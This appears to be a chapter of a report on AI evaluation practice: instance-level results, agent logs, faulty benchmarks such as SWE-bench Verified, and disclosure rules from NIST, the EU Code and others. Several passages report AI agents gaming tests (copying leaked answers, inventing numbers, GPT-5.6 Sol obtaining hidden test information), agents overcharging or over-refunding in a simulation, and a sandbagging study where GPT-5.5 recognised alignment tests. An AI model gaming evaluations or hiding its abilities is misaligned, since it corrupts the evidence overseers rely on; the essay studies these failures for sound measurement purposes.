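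The WikiFact comparison needed both individual scores and run settings. The scores showed that the runs disagreed on about 8% of cases, and the temperature setting could explain the disagreement without either run being faulty. So even if every evaluator reported the settings that the audit looked for, a researcher would still have to pay for a rerun to find out which questions a model got wrong.

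### Breakdowns without error estimates

Benchmark creators could set a better example than those who only run the benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They searched 46,114 papers by keyword, used a language model to discard unsuitable ones, and divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers.

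The papers reported breakdowns more often than the *Science* article might suggest. About 80% gave separate scores for parts of the test, and about 72% described labels on the questions, such as topic or difficulty. Burnell and colleagues had asked for both. The review covers papers from before and after 2023, so it doesn't show whether their article had any influence. It also counts any breakdown, even one by a feature that doesn't affect performance.

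Far fewer papers, only 16.0%, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all of those papers also gave a breakdown, about 64% of all papers would have given a breakdown with neither. Their readers may mistake a gap between two topics for a weakness in the model when the gap would have disappeared with a different set of questions.

Bean and colleagues also recommend an error analysis, in which researchers look for common causes of a model's wrong answers. In particular, researchers should check whether the model failed at something the test was not meant to measure, such as producing a required format. The reviewers didn't record how many papers included one, so there is no percentage to compare with the 16.0%. Their one worked example is GSM8K, whose creators had not done an error analysis. Other researchers have since sorted models' mistakes on GSM8K into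 types and used them to improve later models.

For about 93% of the benchmarks in the review, researchers can calculate the score from a model's outputs alone. This strengthens the case for publishing the outputs, because anyone could then score them again.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It isn't fully independent of the two EvalEval projects, because Jan Batzner is a co-author of all three papers.

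### Is releasing results too much work?

Burnell and colleagues admitted that preparing results for release takes time and earns little credit. Reuel and colleagues go further, arguing that checklists and forms burden evaluators, make different teams repeat the same work, and have never been widely adopted. They instead gather information that people have already published and show what is missing.

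As Jiang and colleagues point out in presenting OpenEval, evaluators already have the full table of answers. Evaluators still have to put it into a form that others can use, but the converters now do most of that for three common harnesses. Batzner and colleagues also offer people who contribute substantially to the database co-authorship of the paper that accompanies a release.

Their other reply is that not sharing results is expensive as well. They estimated the cost of repeating every evaluation in the database, about 230,000 pairs of model and benchmark. They assumed 1,000 questions per benchmark, with 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer, and added 60% for a second model to grade the answers. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, each evaluation costs

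160,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 32,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.96

and the whole database about $221,000. With a more expensive model the total is $368,000. With a very cheap one and no grading it is only about $4,100, which they consider unrealistic.

The $221,000 estimate is rough. Only 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used a language model as a judge, and without any grading the estimate would fall to $138,000. But it also leaves out repeated runs, failed attempts and tests of agents, all of which can cost far more than short questions.

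The saving also depends on what a researcher needs. Someone studying broad trends in scores can use the database and avoid nearly all of the cost. But the database lacks the models' answers for the large majority of results, so anyone who wants to know where the models failed would still have to pay for reruns. Under these assumptions, rerunning one model on one ordinary test costs about a dollar, which is a weak reason to demand that others publish their files. The cost argument is much stronger for large comparisons such as HELM and for models that are no longer available.

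So formatting is no longer much of an excuse for not sharing instance-level results if a team uses one of the three harnesses and saves the models' answers. Companies that test models with their own private software would still have to write a converter.

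## AI agents: why the record of each run matters

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Evaluators usually still score its work as pass or fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that a run may take a handful of model calls or thousands of steps. The score therefore leaves out far more than it does for a multiple-choice question. In their third guideline, Burnell and colleagues list a "partial or full trace" among the results that evaluators should release. The full trace of a run contains the agent's messages, actions and tool calls.

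Suppose three agents are asked to fix a bug in a program, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. The first repairs the faulty code and passes. The second finds the expected answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look, copies it, and also passes. The third writes a sound repair but fails because the tests require a function name that the instructions never mentioned. A file of scores lists the three runs as 1, 1 and 0, so a buyer relying on it would wrongly prefer the second agent to the third.

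### 21,730 runs and their logs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Four of the researchers had also worked on HELM. The paper cites HELM but not the 2023 *Science* article. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, now lists a total of 26,597 runs, though the team has paused adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are.

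An agent run costs about $1.84 on average, while a whole test of 1,000 ordinary questions costs about a dollar by the estimate in the previous section. On the most expensive of the nine agent benchmarks, testing a model cost over $450 on average, and the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Few outsiders can afford to rerun such tests, so the case for publishing the original records is much stronger for agents than for ordinary questions.

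A rerun may not test the same model. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day that version came out, without changing the service's name.

Kapoor and colleagues released the log of every call to a language model, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. They encrypted the files so that programs gathering training data from the web can't read them, but anyone can decrypt them with a script from the website. The encryption therefore prevents accidental contamination but wouldn't stop a developer who wanted the answers. Still, it is an easy way to follow the *Science* article's guidelines without putting readable test questions on the open web.

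One person reading 250 words a minute, at three-quarters of a word per token, would need about 60 years of full-time work to read the logs. The researchers instead used Docent, a program that has a language model (here GPT-5) search each log for behaviour that a person has described. They asked it six kinds of question, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction, checked its own work or gamed the test. Their main analysis covered 1,634 runs on three benchmarks: AssistantBench (research on the web), CORE-Bench (reproducing published scientific results) and SciCode (scientific programming).

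### What the success rates left out

Some agents took shortcuts. In eight AssistantBench runs, an agent came across the expected answer online, in a copy of the test or in a research paper. Scale Labs found the same problem in its own logs of agents that search the web. On CORE-Bench, some agents guessed a plausible result or put invented numbers into the code they were supposed to run.

In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, an agent found the answer to its task in a summary of a paper, decided not to use it, and carried on working. A reader needs to see the steps that followed to distinguish this agent from one that copied the answer.

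Failures also differ in severity, but a web benchmark typically gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number while attempting the task. In TAU-bench's simulation of airline customer service, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. It would matter a great deal to an airline whether an agent made errors like these or merely gave up.

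The TAU-bench examples come from a flawed set-up, however. An agent's scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. TAU-bench's official scaffold also showed the model some worked examples, which included questions from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this in the logs after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they threw out the scores. The wrong charges did occur in the simulation, but they don't show how often an agent would make such mistakes in a sound test.

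Other failures had little to do with the agent's ability. Docent flagged an outside obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode and 40% on CORE-Bench. On AssistantBench, the flag was 24.5 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, but this ratio means little because the rule was to flag runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed.

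Conflicting instructions caused some of the agents' wrong answers on AssistantBench. The test's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's were to mark the task as unsuccessful and write something anyway. When agents explained why they couldn't answer, the grading software counted the explanation as an attempted answer.

Grading errors can change what people conclude about a benchmark. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 with a newer scaffold scored 77.8% by automatic grading. After people corrected the grading by hand, it scored 95.5%, and Princeton University's team declared the benchmark solved.

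Logs are less useful for finding out what would have prevented a failure. CORE-Bench runs in which the agent recovered from a failed search for a file succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the other runs. Recovering may have helped, or the tasks where recovery is easy may be easier overall. Kapoor and colleagues say that to find out, they would have to restore each run to the moment of the error, correct the error and let the agent continue, which they couldn't afford.

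### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Judgements about individual runs can also change the headline number. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

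METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
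|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three estimates come from the same runs. An invented example shows how the scoring of a few runs can change the estimate so much. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 3/10, or 30%. Discarding those four runs gives 3/6, or 50%, and counting them as successes gives 7/10, or 70%.

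To turn a success rate *p* into a time horizon, use the S-shaped curve from the section on ADeLe, with difficulty measured in doublings of the task's length. Then

horizon = 16 hours × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / k)

where *k* is how steeply success falls with each doubling. If *k* is 0.5, the three treatments give horizons of about 5, 16 and 52 hours. Four runs have produced a tenfold range. METR fits its curve to tasks of many lengths together, but long tasks have a similar influence on the result, and there are few of them. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

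All three treatments can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may have just taken an easier route. Counting it as success credits the model with software engineering skill when it has only exploited the test. Discarding the runs would inflate the estimate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, and in Sol's case it also left no data for several of the long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe minimum, because all three rules count any cheating that METR didn't detect as success.

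The choice also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The comparisons of HELM with other sources of scores found that rankings often hold across different test set-ups, but Sol's ranking depends on how the evaluators classify a small number of runs.

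METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also warns that how much a model cheats can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a different evaluator might see more or less cheating.

### Tests that reject correct code

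Sol's score was uncertain because of what the model did, but in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, much of the uncertainty came from the tests. Each of its 500 problems is a bug that developers have since fixed in a public software project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Three software engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in August 2024.

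In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- 49 had tests that insisted on a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function with a certain name, which the description never mentioned.
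- 26 had tests for something the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair of three.
- 7 had other faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently over 64 runs, and a test that rejects correct fixes is one reason a model would fail. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, but unfair tests are probably much less common among problems that o3 solved reliably.

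OpenAI used instance-level results to choose which problems to review. It had 64 results for each problem, so it could direct its reviewers to the 138 where faults were most likely. The statistical methods in the section on OpenEval similarly use the answers of many models to find questions that are likely to be faulty. In both cases, somebody still has to look at the question, the test and the rejected answers to see which of them is wrong.

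A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room left for better programming to raise it.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option with a specific name that the description did not require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's release notes, and roughly which version had introduced it. The solution counted as a success, but the trace suggests that the model relied partly on memory.

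OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. So faulty tests were lowering scores while memorised answers were raising them, and nobody could tell the size of either effect from the total score.

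An agent can pass a test without having memorised the fix if the test environment contains it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer found that its test environment had accidentally included each project's later history, where the model had read the existing fixes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious problems in that benchmark too, in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built to make such audits cheaper by checking individual tasks for missing instructions and faulty grading.

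### What benchmark papers disclose about their runs

Even when the tests are sound, two evaluators can get different scores from the same model. In an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

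They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks of single questions. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it disclosed five things, or four for the older benchmarks, which have no scaffold.

| What the paper should disclose | Agent papers (8) | Older papers (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and subset of the benchmark | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
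| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold row slightly raises the agent papers' mean, which is 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the row lowers it. The cost row is a weaker basis for comparison. One older paper got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper reported training costs but got zero because it gave no costs for running the models. Without the scaffold and cost rows, the agent papers' mean is 0.48 and the older papers' is 0.71, so the gap remains.

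The audit is a pilot in which a single auditor read each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three individual scores. For two agent benchmarks, the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository's documentation. The twelve papers are well known and are not a sample of the field, and later papers that use the same benchmarks may disclose more.

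The audit also differs from what Burnell and colleagues asked for, because it scores papers on how well they describe their runs and gives no credit for releasing the traces. Its row on failures comes closest to the article's request for breakdowns. Of the eight agent papers, only the one on AgentBench got full marks in that row, for a table that counts each type of failure in each of the benchmark's eight environments. Four papers got zero, including those on SWE-bench and GAIA.

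### Who reads the traces, and who may see them

Publishing a trace achieves little unless it is analyzed, and for large tests another language model will usually do the analysis. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends first deciding on the purpose of the analysis, such as checking whether an evaluation worked as intended. This gives the model a specific question to answer, though its answer can still be wrong.

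Kapoor and colleagues checked 116 of Docent's flags by hand, for one question on each of three benchmarks. The flags were right 87%, 94% and 100% of the time. The 100% figure came from 31 runs, so the true rate could be as low as about 90% by the 3/n rule from the section on small groups.

They did not measure how often Docent missed something, because that would have meant reading long logs in which it had found nothing. An automated reader can miss many cases even when most of its flags are right. If 100 runs out of 1,000 involve cheating, and the reader flags 50 runs of which 45 are real cases, then 90% of its flags are right, but it has missed 55 of the 100 cases, and counting its flags would give half the true number.

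Other automated readers have done worse. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared several with human graders. Most were more likely to flag the runs that people considered worse, but their performance varied a lot with the model and the question. One that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures did about as well as guessing.

If the traces are public, others can repeat the search with a better model or a different question. But a trace can contain things that shouldn't be public. An agent that works on real websites or company files may record people's names, messages or passwords, and the log of a hacking test may contain a working attack. Evaluators can remove a password without much loss, but removing the steps of an attack may also remove the evidence that the agent succeeded. This is one reason the rules on withholding hazardous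 material, covered in the next section, are hard to write.

Developers may also want to keep a model's reasoning private, although an agent's intention often becomes visible there before it acts. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

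## Public bodies and developers: what to publish and what to withhold

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning, which was not available to readers of its post. Burnell and colleagues wanted detailed results to be open to everyone, and they asked policy-makers and companies to help. Governments and developers have since written their own guidance on reporting evaluations, and under much of it, some recipients get more detail than others.

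### NIST's draft, and two kinds of accuracy

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which sets out practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. In July, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft. Adoption is voluntary, so a company can publish only an average whatever the final version recommends.

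CAISI also studies the transcripts of AI agents. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, it describes how it used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests, and it wants evaluators to develop shared practices for such reviews. Evaluators can follow that advice without showing their transcripts to anyone else.

A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), gives a statistical reason to keep the result on every question. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. According to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the two can differ and need separate calculations.

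Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times, and each gets 800 of the 1,000 attempts right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of answers | 80% chance of success on every question | Always right on 80 questions, always wrong on 20 |
| Score | 80% | 80% |
| Standard error of benchmark accuracy | 1.3 points | 0 |
| Standard error of generalised accuracy | 1.3 points | 4 points |

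If the evaluators repeat the same questions, B will score exactly 80% again. Its score on new questions depends on how many of them it can't answer, and asking each old question ten times gives no more information about that than asking it once. For A, every attempt is as informative as a new question. A reader who knows only that a model succeeded in 80% of 1,000 attempts can't tell which margin of error applies.

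Keller and colleagues use a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in biostatistics and educational testing. In its simplest form, for one AI model,

log-odds of a right answer to question *i* = *m* + *u*ᵢ

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the chance of success. *m* describes how well the AI model does on a typical question, and *u*ᵢ is how much easier or harder question *i* is than a typical one. The software assumes that the *u* values follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The curve would have almost no width for A and be very wide for B. Generalised accuracy is the average chance of success over the whole curve.

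To estimate the width, the software must match each attempt to its question, so it needs instance-level results. NIST reports that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The method assumes that the test questions are like a random sample from a larger population. Often nobody can define that population, since the people who write a science test don't draw questions from a list of all possible science questions. Generalised accuracy is also an average, so it can hide poor results in one group as easily as an ordinary score can.

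### Five samples for the European regulator

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a more specific commitment. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive details.

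The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the chapter also requires companies to show that their evaluations are reproducible and valid, which includes showing that the results carry over from the test to real conditions.

Five samples are enough to reveal a gross fault. Anyone who looked at five of the empty answers behind Pythia's zero in HELM, for example, would have noticed that something was wrong. If a fault affects a share *f* of the answers, the chance that at least one of five random samples contains it is

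1 − (1 − f)⁵

With five samples, the chance of seeing a fault at least once is 97% if it affects half the answers, 41% if it affects a tenth of them, and 5% if it affects one in a hundred. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a tenth of the answers. Five samples are also too few to calculate a breakdown of the results.

The company also draws the samples itself, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random. The Office would have more reason to trust the samples if the company first handed over a numbered list of all its runs and officials then picked the sample from that list.

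### Canada's post for the international network

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series of posts by members of the international network (also called AAIMES), recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default. The minimum it says they should report includes the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest, but not the individual answers.

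The post does ask for a detailed description of the questions, including their languages and when they were written. One of its examples is a question about who is currently prime minister of Canada. The correct answer changes over time, so a model can lose marks because its knowledge is out of date or because the answer key is.

It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think it is better. That is sound for 100 questions, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is unlikely to be chance. With the same percentage scores on 1,000 questions, the intervals would be 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, which overlap slightly even though the 4-point difference is 2.5 times its standard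 error. Readers with the instance-level results could use Miller's question-by-question comparison instead.

The network distinguishes three kinds of recipient. The public should get enough to understand the results but little that could help somebody misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of any weakness to fix it.

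### Reasons to withhold

Contamination threatens nearly every test whose questions and answers are public. Evaluators sometimes add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and filter it out of their training data. This works only if the string stays with the questions and developers look for it. AAIMES therefore proposes that evaluators never release a whole benchmark dataset.

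NIST has begun to run such tests itself. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

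Test questions are harder to keep secret when only the developer can run the model, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers. The developer may promise not to store them or train on them, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

Some tests contain dangerous information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators may need questions with detailed correct answers about how to make it. For these tests, AAIMES suggests publishing a general description of the dataset, an explanation of how the evaluators created and checked it, and perhaps some artificial examples. Carefully vetted recipients could get the real data if they had a legitimate need for it.

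A record of a successful attack is dangerous for a different reason. If a tester finds wording that makes a model ignore its safety rules, the transcript shows readers how to repeat the attack, even if the question is harmless by itself. The developer needs that information. The public mostly doesn't, but AAIMES would still give them a general description of the test, as long as readers couldn't work out the technique from it.

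Privacy and copyright can also prevent release. A hospital can't publish a patient's scan just because an evaluator used it as a test question.

How long material should be withheld depends on the reason for withholding it. Once a company has fixed its model against an attack, publishing the transcript may do little harm unless the attack also works on other models. Contamination matters only while evaluators still want to use the test. Instructions for making a weapon and most people's medical records remain harmful to publish.

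### Whether OpenEval's safeguards are enough

Jiang and colleagues, who built OpenEval, respond to the contamination objection in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. They argue that secrecy causes problems too. Developers can filter test questions out of their training data more easily if they know what the questions are, and outsiders can look through published answers for signs that a model has seen the test. Where open release would be risky, Jiang and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

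- Evaluators can hold some questions back and use them for independent retests.
- They can give access only to researchers who register and accept conditions, such as a ban on passing the data on.
- They can wait for a fixed period, such as one round of evaluation, before releasing the questions.

They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these arrangements work in practice, and that registering researchers does not remove privacy or copyright limits.

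The safeguards work better against copying than against synthetic training data. A developer can have a language model write thousands of new questions modelled on a released test and train on them. The new questions needn't contain the canary string or any sentence from the original, so filtering out the original text won't remove them. AAIMES concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of the test. It gives no figure, and says that third-party evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

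Jiang and colleagues don't discuss synthetic data made from released tests. Delaying release protects the results of models tested during the delay, but a developer can generate variants of the questions as soon as it ends. Registration helps only if the people with access keep their promises, and a breach would be hard to prove because a synthetic question doesn't show where it came from.

Held-out questions have a weakness, even though they seem like the best defence. In an invented example, an evaluator releases 500 questions from a test and keeps another 500 of the same kind private. A model trained on none of these questions would get 60% on both halves.

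| What the developer trained on | Released half | Held-out half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the test | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| The released questions themselves | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Synthetic variants of the released questions | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The 30-point gap exposes the model that memorised answers. The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points, so an evaluator comparing the halves would find nothing wrong. Training on variants also prepares a model for the held-out questions, because they share the variants' style and subject.

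If the model can now solve unseen questions of this kind, its generalised accuracy in NIST's sense has risen, and the 78% may measure that accurately. But people usually give a test to learn about a broader ability, such as scientific reasoning, and practice on one style of question may have improved that much less. To find out, an evaluator would need questions on the same subject that other people had written to a different plan.

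Withholding the entire test wouldn't fully solve this problem either. Readers need to know what a test contains to interpret its scores, but a developer could use a good description and a few artificial examples to generate practice questions. This practice is probably less effective with fewer real examples, so AAIMES has a reasonable case for withholding a lot. But evaluators will still have to keep writing new questions in the long run.

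### Scores without questions

Most of these objections concern the questions and the text of the answers. An evaluator who has to keep those secret can still publish the score for every question, identifying each question by a code number instead of its text. Each additional kind of information published lets outsiders do more with the results but also reveals more.

| What the evaluator releases | What outsiders can do | What it reveals |
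|---|---|---|
| A code number and each model's score for every question | Estimate uncertainty, compare models question by question, find suspicious questions | Which code numbers are hard |
| Also the features of each question | Break down the results by those features | Roughly what the test covers |
| Also the models' answers | Find refusals and answers that are empty or cut off | Often the question, and any dangerous content in the answer |
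| Also the questions and correct answers | Check the key, re-mark the answers, look for new features | The whole test |

Question-by-question scores become useful on their own when many models have taken the same test, because outsiders can then search for faulty questions with the methods that Truong and colleagues used on HELM's records. They could ask the evaluator to check question 417, for example, without seeing its text.

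Labelling each code number "printed" or "handwritten" would have been enough for the receipt test at the start. A buyer could then have discovered that System X couldn't read handwriting, and none of the photographs would have entered anyone's training data. But the buyer could have used only the features that the evaluators had recorded.

Individual scores carry a small risk of their own, because a developer who gets them for every new version of a model can see which kinds of question it still fails and train on those. Evaluators can limit this by restricting the number of attempts or delaying the scores. A delay does help here, since developers are mostly interested in results for the version they're working on. For a test about weapons, evaluators should also be careful about publishing the features of each question, because somebody could use a list of the steps a model explains correctly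 to judge when to trust it.

The *Science* article similarly covers results in its third guideline and information about the test instances in its fourth. Burnell and colleagues wanted both, but an evaluator who can't follow the fourth guideline can still follow much of the third. The risk of contamination is therefore a poor reason to publish only an average, even though it is a good reason to withhold questions.

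### What OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report

In May 2026, OpenAI published advice on independent testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. The company recommends that evaluators say whether the claim they are testing is about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how several models compare under the same conditions. It also recommends that they describe the tasks, the software around the model, and the time and computing power the model had.

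Those details can change the result a great deal. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the token limit for models in simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound.

OpenAI also asks evaluators for some information about individual results. They should report how many samples were spoiled by the model's refusals, check for shortcuts, leaked answers and broken tasks, and show readers which apparent successes they disqualified and why. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an earlier model than Sol, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and removed successes that came from exploiting the test.

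A nearly perfect score can leave out important information, as a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research shows. Apollo, which studies deception in AI models, tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it learned that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or not release it. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. Comparison samples without the threat showed no such signs. The model may have answered honestly because it suspected a test, so the scores are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

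Apollo could find this because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR this kind of access since GPT-5 when they needed it to look for deception or awareness of testing. Readers of the published report see the 52% figure but can't check how Apollo classified individual samples.

OpenAI does not ask evaluators to publish the result on every question, and it makes the disclosures it does ask for subject to security and confidentiality. This is much less than the *Science* article asks for, even though OpenAI relied on question-level results for its own audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. Confidential results can help a developer fix a model, but they are much less useful to a customer deciding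 whether to rely on it.

### Access for evaluators, evidence for everyone else

Companies have been promising outside evaluators more access. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no uniform rules govern such work. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided and says evaluators may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

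Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of this access useful. The main difficulty, as its title suggests, is that other people have to take the evaluator's word, even if the evaluator has read everything, unless they can check some of the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A favourable report that nobody can check could have this effect, because the company could advertise it even if it was wrong.

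More access also can't make up for a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results show much about a model beyond the settings in which evaluators tested it.

A regulator can sometimes have an evaluator's work checked without publishing the transcripts. Suppose an evaluator reads 500 confidential transcripts and reports that the agent cheated in 20 of them, or 4%. The regulator picks 50 of the transcripts at random, and a second evaluator reads them using the same definition of cheating. If the first report is right, the second evaluator should find about two cases. If the agent cheated in 100 of the 500 runs, the second evaluator should find about ten, and the chance of finding two or fewer is less than 0.2%. The AI Office could arrange something like this under the EU's Code,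 because it can ask for more than the first five samples. The public would have better evidence that the published 4% was roughly right, without seeing the transcripts.
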